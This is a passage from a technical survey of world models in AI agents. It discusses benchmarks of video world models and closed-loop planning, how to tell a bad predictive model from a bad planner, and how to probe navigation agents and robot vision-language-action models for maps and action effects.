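Standard measures of picture similarity can miss this decline. Oasis's score on one of them, SSIM, was 0.36 at both 5 and 50 blocks, while its consistency score fell by almost two thirds. The models often kept generating a believable village that no longer matched the one in the recording.

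Much of the failure comes from limited memory. Every model except WorldMem received only the latest 32 frames, and the longest walks last about 1,200 frames, so the input usually no longer included views of the starting point. The low scores show that these systems can't keep a place consistent, but they don't show whether the systems could do so if they still had the earlier views. WorldMem, which builds on Oasis, can retrieve earlier views. It did much better than Oasis at 5 blocks but no better at 30 or 50, so retrieval alone was not enough at the longer distances.

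The consistency score also has a weakness. On the longer A–B–C–A walks, MineWorld's score rose from 0.330 at 30 blocks to 0.376 at 50. Lian and colleagues explain that these walks often leave the village, and that any picture of grass and sky matches any other. This may also help explain why the Navigation World Model's score hardly falls with distance. A tester could measure how much of the score comes from generic scenery by scoring each generated return against a recording from a different village.

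### Why better pictures may not give better plans

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested whether video models help agents succeed. They connected a range of image and video models to the same planning loop. A policy proposes several plans, the video model generates what the agent would see under each, and a second policy scores the results and picks a plan. The agent then acts, observes and starts again. This is a *closed-loop* test, because each decision affects what the agent observes next. The table compares a vision-language model acting alone with the best result that any of the models added:

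| Task | Alone | With the best predictive model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Walk to the place shown in a photograph | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Explore a building and answer a question (score out of 100) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Move objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

Picking the best of many models inflates these results somewhat. The gain with the robot arm is four trials out of 200, and video models without extra training on the task gave no gain. In the recognition and question-answering tasks, the agent could also use the generated pictures as evidence for its answer, so only the navigation and robot-arm results are purely about choosing actions.

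*Controllability* was a better guide to success than the visual appeal of the video, which was a poor one. Zhang and colleagues measure controllability by how closely the generated views match the real views after the same actions. Extra training on examples of actions and their results raised the 14-billion-parameter model Wan2.1 from 58.3% to 62.6% on the recognition task. After similar training, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters reached 61.0%, ahead of a newer and much larger model without it (59.5%). However, the top score of 64.8% came from Runway Gen4, a commercial video generator that had no extra training and took its instructions as text.

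The controllability measure also depends partly on picture quality, since a blurry prediction of the right view scores lower. Comparing predictions for different actions from the same start, as Pandya did, shows more clearly whether a model responds correctly to actions.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 14 models of robot manipulation. An overall score for video quality correlated strongly with human ratings (0.825) but only weakly with success when the models planned a robot's actions (0.360). The planning test covered only six models, so the second figure is rough. A separate network also had to convert each video into movements, and it may have caused some of the failures. The models' best success rates were 20% on one task and 35% on another, while an ordinary robot policy, π0.5, reached 77% and 66%.

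Sharp pictures are only part of the problem, because a model can also be more accurate on average and still give worse plans. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, gave four models the same planner and had them steer a simulated robot around moving obstacles:

| Model | Prediction error, 10 steps | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-style | 0.720 | 12% |
| Group of three networks | 0.898 | 38% |
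| Physics plus learned correction | 1.176 | 18% |
| Learned, no physics | 1.470 | 14% |

Compared with the last model, the Dreamer-style model had half the error but planned about equally well, and the group of three networks was more accurate but planned much worse. Average error counts a mistake in open space the same as one beside an obstacle, though only the second is likely to cause a crash. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot can't see everything and small mistakes can end a run. Where the whole state is visible and the cost function is smooth, lower error tends to bring better plans. *Second Thoughts* (2026) adds that planners can exploit regions that the training data barely cover, which is another reason a model with low average error can produce a bad plan.

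Engineers also use predictive models to test other policies without a real robot. This works only if policies that succeed in the model also succeed in reality. *ProWorld* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation was 0.95 for its own model, 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World. Ctrl-World had done well when used to test policies in Shang and colleagues' simulator, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

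Success rates can also be inflated even when the correlation is high. According to the line *ProWorld* fitted to its results, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 19% of the time. Without examples of failure in the training data, the figure would be 26%.

### Giving the agent a perfect simulator

*World-in-World* requires the agent to compare predicted futures. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) instead lets agents decide when to use a predictive model. At each step, an agent can either act or try an action in an exact copy of the environment. The predictions are therefore always right, so any failure to benefit must come from how the agents use them.

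The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake, finding things in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The table shows five of the nine models:

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
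| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average. GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%, but it did slightly worse at finding things in the house. In many of the failures, agents went round in loops or kept planning without making progress. Agents also tended to use a simulation to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several options.

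Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, but this doesn't show that simulating caused the failures, because an agent probably asks for more simulations when a task is hard. Forcing agents to simulate before acting is a better test, and it lowered success further. But as Qian and colleagues describe the procedure, each simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited steps, so some of the drop in success may come from having fewer real moves. A fairer comparison would limit only the real moves.

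In *World-in-World*, by contrast, more simulation helped despite imperfect predictions. Raising the average number of simulations per episode from 3 to 11 increased one model's success at recognising objects from 53.4% to 61.0%. The tasks differ, but a likely reason for the contrast is that *World-in-World* used a fixed procedure that made the agent compare its options. Qian and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 and left out Claude and Gemini, so newer agents may use a simulator better.

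### Separating a bad model from a bad planner

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends treating the world model, which predicts what would happen, and the planner, which chooses what to do, as separate parts that a tester can swap. When an agent with a learned model fails, the tester can replace that model with a perfect simulator and change nothing else. If the agent then succeeds, the learned model caused the failure. If it still fails, the planner or its scoring rule is flawed, and the learned model may be too.

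Thakkar and colleagues made this swap in a task where the robot had to push a box to a target:

| What the planner used | Success |
|---|---|
| True simulator | 100% |
| Model that first decides what will move | 23% |
| Model that predicts every position | 0% |
| No planner, random actions | 15% |

The planner was clearly good enough, so the models caused the failures. Both scored zero at first because the planner kept querying them on situations missing from their training data. Training on more varied data raised one model's score to 23%, which is not significantly better than acting at random. A hand-written controller succeeded 95% of the time, which shows that the task is possible without perfect predictions.

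Pandya's results show how the same swap can reveal a bad planner. One planner began each search from the policy's latest suggestion, and the other from its own previous plan. With a perfect simulator, the first covered 89.9% of the target, about 13 points more than with the learned model. The second covered only 49.4%, no better than its 51.1% with the learned model in the main experiment, so improving the world model would not have helped it.

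A tester can also replace the learned model with the simulator in one part of the planning process at a time. Pandya used the simulator only to score plans that the learned model had helped propose, which raised coverage by 12.2 points. Using the simulator only to propose plans brought no detectable gain. The learned model's main weakness was therefore in scoring plans.

A perfect simulator can also give the agent information it shouldn't have. If the robot doesn't know where the mug is, a simulated copy of the real flat still has the mug in the right place, and the planner can find it by trying each room in simulation. Replacing the robot's model with the simulator then corrects the robot's belief as well as its predictions, and the tester can't tell which was wrong. To test the predictions alone, the tester can start the simulator from the state the robot believes it is in, with the mug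 wherever the robot thinks it is. Running the simulator again from the true state shows how much of the remaining failure comes from the mistaken belief.

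## Decoding a map from a navigating agent's memory

Many navigation agents have no separate predictive model that a tester could run or replace. What such an agent has learned about a building during a run is stored in its memory, which in a recurrent network is a list of unlabelled numbers. To find out whether those numbers encode a map, a tester can train a *decoder*, a probe that outputs a position or a whole floor plan.

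### The procedure

1. Freeze the agent, so that training the decoder cannot change it. Otherwise the training might create the map it was meant to find.
2. Let the agent do its usual task in many buildings. At each step, save its memory together with the ground truth, such as a plan that marks every square as free or blocked.
3. Train the decoder to predict the ground truth from the memory alone.
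4. Test it in buildings that neither the agent nor the decoder met in training.
5. Compare its score with the scores of several controls.

Testing the decoder on new buildings matters because memories from the same run resemble each other. If the tester mixed all the recordings and held out a random tenth, the decoder could identify a flat from its training data and reproduce the plan. In a new flat, the details of the layout have to come from the agent's memory, although the decoder can still supply general facts, such as that corridors have two walls.

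### Linear and flexible decoders

A linear decoder multiplies each number in the memory by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A flexible decoder, usually a small neural network, can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. Suppose two units in the robot's memory encode whether the bedroom door is open, and the door is open when exactly one of them is active. A flexible decoder can learn this rule, but a linear decoder can get at most three of the four combinations right, so it would miss information the robot has stored. However, a more flexible decoder can also do more of the agent's work itself, such as adding up a list of past movements to find out where the robot is.

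The choice between a linear and a flexible decoder can change the result a great deal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded the contents of every cell in a grid world from a language-model agent's activations. On grids of 11 by 11 cells, the flexible decoder was 75.7% accurate and the linear one 39.1%. The paper takes this gap as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, and *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets such gaps in the same way. But the flexible decoder may also have computed part of the grid itself.

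### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself rather than read from the representation. A *control task* replaces the real labels with random ones, and each item keeps its random label whenever it recurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

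Suppose the robot's memories come from 50 rooms, and a probe has to say whether the current room has a window. For the control task, the tester tosses a coin for each room and labels every memory from that room "heads" or "tails". The results might look like this:

| Probe | Window | Coin toss | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Flexible | 92% | 88% | 4 points |

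The flexible probe predicts windows slightly more accurately than the linear probe (92% versus 90%), but it can learn almost any set of labels for these rooms, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the robot's memory represents windows. The linear probe's accuracy is much stronger evidence.

Hewitt and Liang found the same pattern when they probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. The flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the flexible probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

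Control tasks must be adapted for maps. If the test rooms are all new, no probe can predict their coin-flip labels, so every probe scores about 50% on the control task. The random labels must therefore depend on something that recurs in every building, such as the number of steps since the start. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for the successive internal states of a language model. One of its controls gives all the states at the same position in the sequence a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which shows whether the probe can distinguish those states or detects only their position. For the robot, a tester could shuffle the floor plans among all the memories recorded at step 200.

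When the decoder predicts a position, the tester can compare errors instead. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true answers, trains the probe on them again, and calculates

$$\text{error reduction}=1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the shuffled task}}$$

If a decoder misplaces the robot's charger by 1 metre on average, and the shuffled version misplaces it by 4 metres, the error reduction is 0.75.

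When selectivity is low, the tester cannot tell what the probe has relied on (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), so the result does not show that the information is missing. Random labels may also be easy to learn because of the representation rather than the probe. For example, a memory that makes every room easy to recognise also makes each room's coin-toss label easy to memorise. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had a problem of this kind. It scored 74% on a control task, and by that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite.

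Three further controls replace the decoder's input and leave the labels alone:

| What the decoder receives | What a good score would mean |
|---|---|
| Memory from a different run | The decoder is guessing from what buildings are usually like |
| Memory of an untrained copy of the agent, led along the same path | Any network of this design retains the information, whether or not it has learned to navigate |
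| The agent's raw observations | The decoder can work out the map without the agent |

### What blind agents remembered

The standard example of this kind of study is still Wijmans and colleagues' 2023 work on blind navigation agents. The agents had to reach a point given by its coordinates, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start, in simulated copies of real houses. They sensed only their own position and heading, and at each step they could move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees or stop. The training rewarded progress towards the goal, and neither the training nor the network's design required a map.

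The blind agents' success rate of 95.1% was about the same as that of an agent with a depth camera (94.0%), but their routes were less direct. SPL, a standard measure of path efficiency, divides the length of the shortest route by the length of the route taken, counts failures as zero, and averages over all runs. The blind agents scored 62.9% and the agent with the camera 83.0%. As a baseline, Wijmans and colleagues wrote a simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits. Even when given the better direction around each wall, it scored 46.0%.

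To find out how far back the agents' memory reached, the experimenters rebuilt it at every step from only the most recent observations. Performance improved as they included more steps, up to about 1,000, over which the agents travelled 89 metres on average. The exact figure is uncertain because the agents had never trained with a memory that started in the middle of a run. Agents trained with a short memory performed better under that limit than agents that were not. But even with 256 steps, the longest memory that was practical to train, they did not match the agents with unlimited memory.

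Wijmans and colleagues then trained a flexible decoder to draw a floor plan from the 3,072 numbers in an agent's final memory. They scored it only on places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, using *intersection over union*, which is the area that both plans mark as free divided by the area that at least one of them marks as free. If the true plan has ten free squares, and the decoder marks ten squares of which five are right, the score is 5/15, or 33%. Over 5,000 runs, the decoder averaged 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same paths. The decoded maps were rough, but learning to navigate had clearly added to the information in the memory.

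It is less clear how much of each map came from the agent's memory. In one example, an agent had walked close to a wall, and the decoder drew a second wall parallel to it, forming a corridor. The decoder may have added that wall because it had learned common layouts from other houses, and Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that predicting places the agent never visited requires such regularities. They do not explain the 20-point gap, because the decoder for the untrained network could learn them too. However, the gap could arise if training led the agents to keep a better record of their path, and the decoder then drew free space around it. Comparing these results with those of a decoder trained on the path itself would show how much the memory contains beyond the path.

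### Moving a memory into another agent

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether another agent could use the first agent's memory to navigate. They modelled the test on a study in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's route.

In one experiment, a blind agent first finds its way from a start to a goal. The experimenters then copy its final memory into a second blind agent of the same design and place that agent at the same start. The second agent has trained in other houses to make such trips with a transplanted memory. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

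This difference of 22 points overstates the value of the memory. The recipient had its own training on the task, and the test left out every trip on which the original agent had failed. That exclusion alone would raise the original agent's score to about 66%. A fairer comparison is with recipients that trained in the same way but started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path. Recipients given the original agent's memory did better than both, by 13 points of path efficiency and 4 points of success. The untrained network's memory was no better than an empty one, so the benefit came from what the original agent had learned to store.

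The memory helped about equally when the recipients had to go from the goal back to the start, so they were not just replaying the journey. On trips where the original agent had taken an inefficient route, the recipient's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of that route, and 0.55 metres on the way back. Cutting across the corners of rooms could produce distances this small, but they still mean that recipients crossed floor the original agent had not. In another version, the experimenters switched off the recipients' position sense. The recipients could still often complete trips of up to five metres using only the transplanted memory and their own past actions.

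A transplant shows that the stored information is good enough to act on, which a decoded picture does not. But the recipient learns how to use the memory during its own training, so it is a very flexible probe that outputs movements. Its success does not show that the original agent navigated by the same information. Showing that would require changing the memory while the original agent was using it.

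### Forgotten excursions

Further decoders predicted where an agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, their average error was 1.0 metre, about 69% lower than the 3.2 metres for decoders given memories from other runs.

The decoders did worse on *excursions*, detours that loop back to roughly where they began. Wijmans and colleagues labelled 216 runs by hand and found that 62% contained at least one excursion, with an average length of 101 steps. They conclude that the agents forget detours and keep only what matters for reaching the goal, which would make the map depend on the task. A robot with such a memory might pass through the bedroom on its way to the kitchen and later have to search the bedroom for a mug it had already passed.

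The decoding errors may have another explanation. A decoder can guess the middle of a direct route from its two ends but cannot guess a detour that way, so it would do worse on detours even if the memory held both equally well. Wijmans and colleagues also note that recipients skipped the original agents' excursions, and suggest that forgetting is part of the reason. But an agent that remembered a dead end would avoid it too. A more direct test would compare pairs of runs that differ only in whether the agent entered a side room. If even a flexible decoder with plenty of data could not tell the two memories apart, the agent would very probably have forgotten the visit.

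### Why a probe can fail

Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map decoding with an agent that had a depth camera, and the two measures they used gave opposite results:

| Memory | Intersection over union | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained sighted agent | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Untrained network | 42.9% | 53.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of free squares and the share of blocked squares that the decoder labels correctly, so guessing scores 50%. If 43 of 100 squares are free and a decoder marks every square as free, its intersection over union is 43% and its balanced accuracy is 50%. The untrained network's scores are close to these, so its slightly higher intersection over union may reflect no information about the layout. The trained agent's balanced accuracy is higher, at 61.8%, but that is hardly a clear map. A transplant could not settle the question, because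 sighted agents already take nearly the shortest route, which would leave a recipient little room to improve.

In *Learning with a Mole* (2023), two measures also ranked a pair of agents differently. In new scenes, the maps decoded from one agent overlapped more with the real layout (31.0% against 19.8%) but were worse for planning routes (10.1 against 14.7 on a measure of path efficiency). Wrongly marking one doorway as blocked barely changes the overlap, but it can cut off a whole room when planning a route.

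Wijmans and colleagues suspect that a sighted agent has easier solutions than building a map. It might keep only a sparse record of which places connect and use its camera for the details. *Learning with a Mole* addresses this concern by giving the sighted agent's memory to a blind agent during training, so the memory has to contain whatever the blind agent needs to find its way.

A failed probe shows only that one decoder, with a certain amount of data, could not read one kind of map from one part of the agent at one time. There are several possible reasons besides the absence of a map:

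- The decoder may be too simple, or may have had too few examples.
- The agent may store the layout in another form, such as a list of connected rooms, when the tester asked for distances.
- The tester may have recorded from the wrong part of the network, like somebody who recorded only the place cells of Duvelle and Grieves' rats.
- The map may exist only briefly. In the grid-world study of a language-model agent, the decoded map became significantly less accurate after the model had reasoned about what to do.

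If a decoder fails to recover a map from an agent's memory, a tester can learn more by trying the same decoder on an agent that is likely to have one. *Teaching Agents how to Map* (2021) describes a sighted recurrent agent that had no map built into its design but received additional training on spatial relations. Its success at finding a series of objects rose from 16.7% to 43.0%, so an ordinary recurrent memory can evidently hold useful spatial information when trained to do so. If the decoder can read a layout from this agent but not from one without the extra training, the decoder probably didn't cause the failure.

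Even with good evidence that an agent has no map, we can infer little about how well it navigates, because a robot that always has a clear view of the next doorway may not need a map.

### Sighted robots and multimodal models

The evidence on sighted agents has improved since 2023 but is still weaker than the evidence on blind ones. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022) found that sighted agents encode which nearby locations they can reach, whether the target is visible and how far they have come from the start, but an agent could store all of these without having a map.

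Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, studied a physical robot over 262 runs in a real building. They decoded a plan of the free space in a three-by-three-metre area from the robot's recurrent memory, both in simulation and from real recordings. This is the clearest sign so far that a sighted agent's memory contains some of the layout of its surroundings. However, their main results include no untrained network for comparison, which matters because the untrained sighted network that Wijmans and colleagues tested did surprisingly well on overlap. When Janny and colleagues erased the robot's memory every three seconds, its success rate fell from 100% to 75%. The robot therefore made some use of older memories but could usually succeed without them, whereas the blind agents depended on theirs.

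In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a recurrent agent that sees only the three-by-three block of cells around it. The agent reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes. They compared its memory with images of the paths it took and found ten shared patterns, each with a correlation above 0.8. Disturbing the parts of the memory involved in these patterns halved the agent's success rate. But because they compared the memory with the agent's paths and not with the walls of the maze, the result is better evidence for a memory of routes than for a map. The method also searches for the combinations that correlate best, so it needs a comparison with shuffled data, just as a decoder does.

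An agent's training task seems to matter as much as what it can see. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) trained transformers on different navigation tasks in a grid. In a model that learned to forage, a linear probe could read the coordinates of each location accurately ($R^2$ about 0.93). Models that learned shortest paths had no such clear map, and one represented locations on opposite sides of the grid's central axis almost identically. This supports Wijmans and colleagues' suspicion that agents build maps when the task has no easier solution.

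Testers of multimodal models have to separate the layout of a room from its appearance in the picture. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, with 16 frames from each of 1,000 artificial scenes, and kept the training and test scenes separate. It also rendered each scene twice more, once with the objects' colours swapped and once with their positions swapped. A representation of layout should change when the positions change and stay the same when only the colours change.

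*CueClash* (2026) adds a control for information in the flat image. It probes two open models and also trains a decoder given only each object's position and apparent size in the picture. If a probe of a model's activations does no better than this decoder, it gives no evidence that the model has inferred depth. This control matters because *CueClash* found that even frontier models judge three-dimensional relations largely by how objects appear in the picture.

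Probes have found at best partial maps in language models that read about space. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), probes for spatial variables reached an $R^2$ of at most 0.37 to 0.40, and the representations were short-lived and differed from task to task. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (September 2026) noted that it was still unclear how multimodal models store navigation concepts when they follow spoken or written directions through a building.

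The control with raw observations is also more important for these models than it was for the blind agents. If a decoder finds information in a recurrent agent's memory, the agent must have kept it there, but a model with a long context window still has every earlier image. A flexible decoder with access to the activations for all of those images could assemble a floor plan that the model itself never put together.

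## Probing robot policies for the effects of actions

Since 2025, several groups have looked inside vision-language-action models for representations of the effects of actions, which a floor plan decoded from an agent's memory leaves out.

### From pictures to movements

OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, receives a written instruction and one picture. It converts each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, or *embedding*, and a language model processes the embeddings and the instruction layer by layer. The model then outputs seven numbers, one at a time, that set how far the gripper moves and rotates and whether it closes. The robot carries out the action, takes a new picture and starts again. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this design with that of π0 and π0.5, in which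 a second network uses the language model's activations to generate an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements.

Both designs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, and neither contains an explicit world model. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, OpenVLA does no explicit planning beyond what it learned from its training data.

These models encode the robot's current state. Buurmeijer and colleagues trained linear probes on four of them and could predict the gripper's position accurately ($R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00). Some of the models receive sensor readings from the arm, so their probes may partly be recovering that input, but this doesn't apply to OpenVLA, which receives only the image.

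Decoding an object's present position from a policy's activations is weak evidence that the policy represents the effects of actions. Any policy that can pick up a mug needs some information about where the mug is. It could combine that information with a habit, such as closing the gripper once the mug is between its fingers, without representing that the mug would fall if the gripper opened.

### Predicting how the scene will change

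Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, therefore probed for changes. They averaged the embeddings of all the patches in a picture to get one vector $e_t$ for the scene at step $t$. The *transition vector* is the difference between the scene $K$ steps later and the scene now, and the probe $g$ has to predict it from the model's activations $h_t$:

$$e_{t+K}-e_t\approx g(h_t)$$

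They predicted the difference because a probe could do well on the next scene itself by copying the current one.

The data came from 400 episodes (66,931 steps) of the four groups of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. Molinari and colleagues trained linear probes and small neural networks on four of the model's layers. The table gives the best score on test data for each group, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average change:

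| Steps ahead ($K$) | Long tasks | Goal tasks | Object tasks | Spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.114 | 0.183 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.213 | 0.320 | 0.246 |
| 10 | 0.334 | 0.427 | 0.551 | 0.465 |
| 30 | 0.515 | 0.523 | 0.667 | 0.621 |

The baseline probes used only the embeddings. The best probe with access to the activations beat the best baseline probe in all 16 cases. In 12 of them it also received the embeddings, so the result shows that the activations improve the prediction, not that they are sufficient on their own. All 123 probes with a positive score also beat versions trained on shuffled labels.

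The middle layers worked best for predictions 10 or 30 steps ahead. Linear probes scored higher than the neural networks in 42 of 48 comparisons, though the difference was statistically significant at the 95% level in only 13. Molinari and colleagues acknowledge that 400 episodes may have been too few to train the neural networks well.

Molinari and colleagues also compared checkpoints. In an early version of OpenVLA, the activations sometimes did worse than the embeddings. In versions with extra training on LIBERO, the activations' advantage was smaller than in the main model. The researchers conclude that broad pretraining builds the world model, but a single early version is weak evidence for a trend. It is also odd that extra training on LIBERO would weaken a model of how LIBERO's objects move.

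### The confound from testing only chosen actions

Molinari and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of an internal world model. A simpler explanation is that the activations encode the current scene and the action the model is about to take, and the probe learns what usually follows from them.

Let $f$ be the environment's true dynamics, so that $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$. If a fixed policy $\pi$ chooses every action, then

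$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,\pi(s_t))$$

and the next state depends on the current state alone. The recordings contain no information about what $f$ does with any other action. Suppose a robot always opens the bedroom door by pulling it. In one flat, pushing would also work, and in another, pushing would jam the door. Both flats produce the same recordings, so a probe gets the same score in both, whatever the policy represents about pushing.

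If this explanation is right, probes should also do better with activations than with embeddings, because the embeddings contain only the picture, while later layers work out what to do. Buurmeijer and colleagues could partly read the intended movement from OpenVLA's activations before the model had output any of it. If the gripper is around the mug and the model is about to move up, a probe can predict that the mug will rise. A stricter baseline would give the probe the embeddings plus the actions the robot took, including all 30 for the longest predictions. If the activations still did better, the intended actions could not fully explain their advantage.

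Molinari and colleagues attribute the rise in scores with $K$ to noise, which swamps the small changes between neighbouring steps. Noise is probably part of the reason, but the longer predictions may also depend on demonstrations of one task tending to follow the same course. A probe that detects how far the task has progressed can then predict much of what comes next.

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on π0.5 that predicted the remaining fraction of a task with an $R^2$ of 0.95. When they changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but kept the picture the same, the probe's output hardly changed. It was therefore probably relying on the picture and not on what the robot was supposed to do. A probe trained on swapped instructions did respond to the swap, but its $R^2$ on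 the original instructions was only 0.33.

### Making the action an input to the probe

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the probe a candidate action chunk and ask it to predict a physical quantity after the robot has carried out that chunk. Let $x$ be the present state, $\lambda(x)$ the model's activations, and $\psi$ a quantity such as the height of a mug. An ordinary linear probe reads the present value as a weighted sum of the activations, with one fixed list of weights $w$:

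$$\psi(x)\approx\langle\lambda(x),w\rangle$$

If $F_u(x)$ is the state after the robot executes chunk $u$, the action-conditioned probe is

$$\psi(F_u(x))\approx\langle\lambda(x),\gamma_\psi(u)\rangle$$

The weights $\gamma_\psi(u)$ now depend on the chunk. Moving up and moving left need different weights, but a single rule has to produce the weights for every chunk, and each chunk's weights have to work in every state.

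The rule starts from the chunk's *signature*, which lists the total of each command and totals that depend on the order of the commands. A vehicle that turns by 0.2 radians and then drives one metre ends up about 20 centimetres to the side of its original line. If it drives first, it stays on the line. The totals for turning and driving are the same in both cases, but the order-dependent totals differ.

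Jeong and colleagues prove that for any finite list of quantities and any margin of error, a representation and a rule exist that predict the quantities within that margin. The proof constructs the representation from the environment's equations of motion. It requires smooth equations, bounded commands and a short chunk. Sudden contacts, such as a gripper knocking over a mug, violate the smoothness condition. The proof is not evidence that training has produced such a representation in OpenVLA or any other network.

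### Thirty-two chunks from each saved state

For that evidence, Jeong and colleagues turned to OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs eight actions at a time. They used one simulated task, putting two mugs on two plates, and saved states from 50 runs. At 404 of these states, they restored the simulator 32 times and executed a different chunk each time: the policy's own and 31 smooth variations on it. The table shows how well four kinds of probe predicted the mugs' movements in runs that were not in the training data ($R^2$):

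| Movement | Ignores the chunk | Chunk has the same effect in every state | Effect depends on the state | Flexible neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White mug, forward or back | 0.878 | 0.933 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
| White mug, sideways | 0.806 | 0.895 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| White mug, up or down | 0.825 | 0.877 | 0.918 | 0.941 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, forward or back | 0.656 | 0.801 | 0.901 | 0.934 |
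| Yellow-and-white mug, sideways | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.979 | 0.983 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, up or down | 0.813 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.939 |

(The source labels the horizontal directions only as $x$ and $y$.)

The action-conditioned probe, which lets a chunk's effect depend on the state, did better than the probe that gives each chunk the same effect in every state. We would expect this if the activations distinguish, for example, a mug in the gripper from a mug on the table, since moving the gripper up lifts only the mug it holds. The flexible network brought little further improvement.

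However, a probe given no information about the chunk scored between 0.656 and 0.908. Jeong and colleagues explain that the policy's own chunk is a function of its activations, so the probe can predict from them what the policy was about to do. The alternatives were variations on that chunk, so most of them presumably had similar results.

This makes one of the main comparisons less impressive. Jeong and colleagues report that the present-position probe predicts the white mug's height after a chunk with an $R^2$ of 0.64, and that the action-conditioned probe reaches 0.95. But adding a prediction that ignores the chunk already raises the 0.64 to 0.92, so information about which chunk the robot executed adds only 0.03.

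A second problem is that the probe may have learned the physics from the thousands of simulated outcomes it trained on. Even if the activations encode only that the white mug is in the gripper, the rule $\gamma_\psi$ can learn that upward chunks raise a mug in the gripper. The results therefore support the claim that the representation encodes the features of the present state needed to work out what an action will do to the objects, which is weaker than Jeong and colleagues' conclusion that it encodes the effects themselves.

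Running the same probe on other representations would help, because their comparisons vary the kind of probe but not the kind of representation. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*. They trained probes to predict whether a robot would eventually succeed. On unfamiliar tasks, activations from π0.5 gave an $R^2$ of 0.55, while DINOv2 and CLIP, general vision models not trained on robot actions, gave 0.51. An untrained random projection gave 0.39.

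### Steering with the probe

Jeong and colleagues also tested *steering*, which means shifting a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. They left the simulated arm and mugs where they were and shifted the activations that enter the action head, the last part of the network, which turns them into a chunk. The direction of the shift was

$$J^{\top}c$$

where $c$ lists how strongly the probe expects each entry in the chunk's signature to raise the quantity, and $J$ lists how each entry responds to each activation. In other words, they looked for the shift that changes the chunk in the way the probe predicts will, for example, lift the mug.

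The table compares this direction with two simpler ones. The figures are the median difference, in millimetres, between the strongest shift forwards and the strongest shift backwards:

| Quantity to increase | Probe and action head | Action-conditioned probe alone | Present-position probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| White mug's height | +12.9 | +2.1 | −2.2 |
| Yellow-and-white mug's height | +11.2 | +5.5 | −2.1 |
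| White mug's closeness to its plate | +11.9 | +7.6 | −11.3 |
| Yellow-and-white mug's closeness to its plate | +12.2 | +9.2 | +3.5 |

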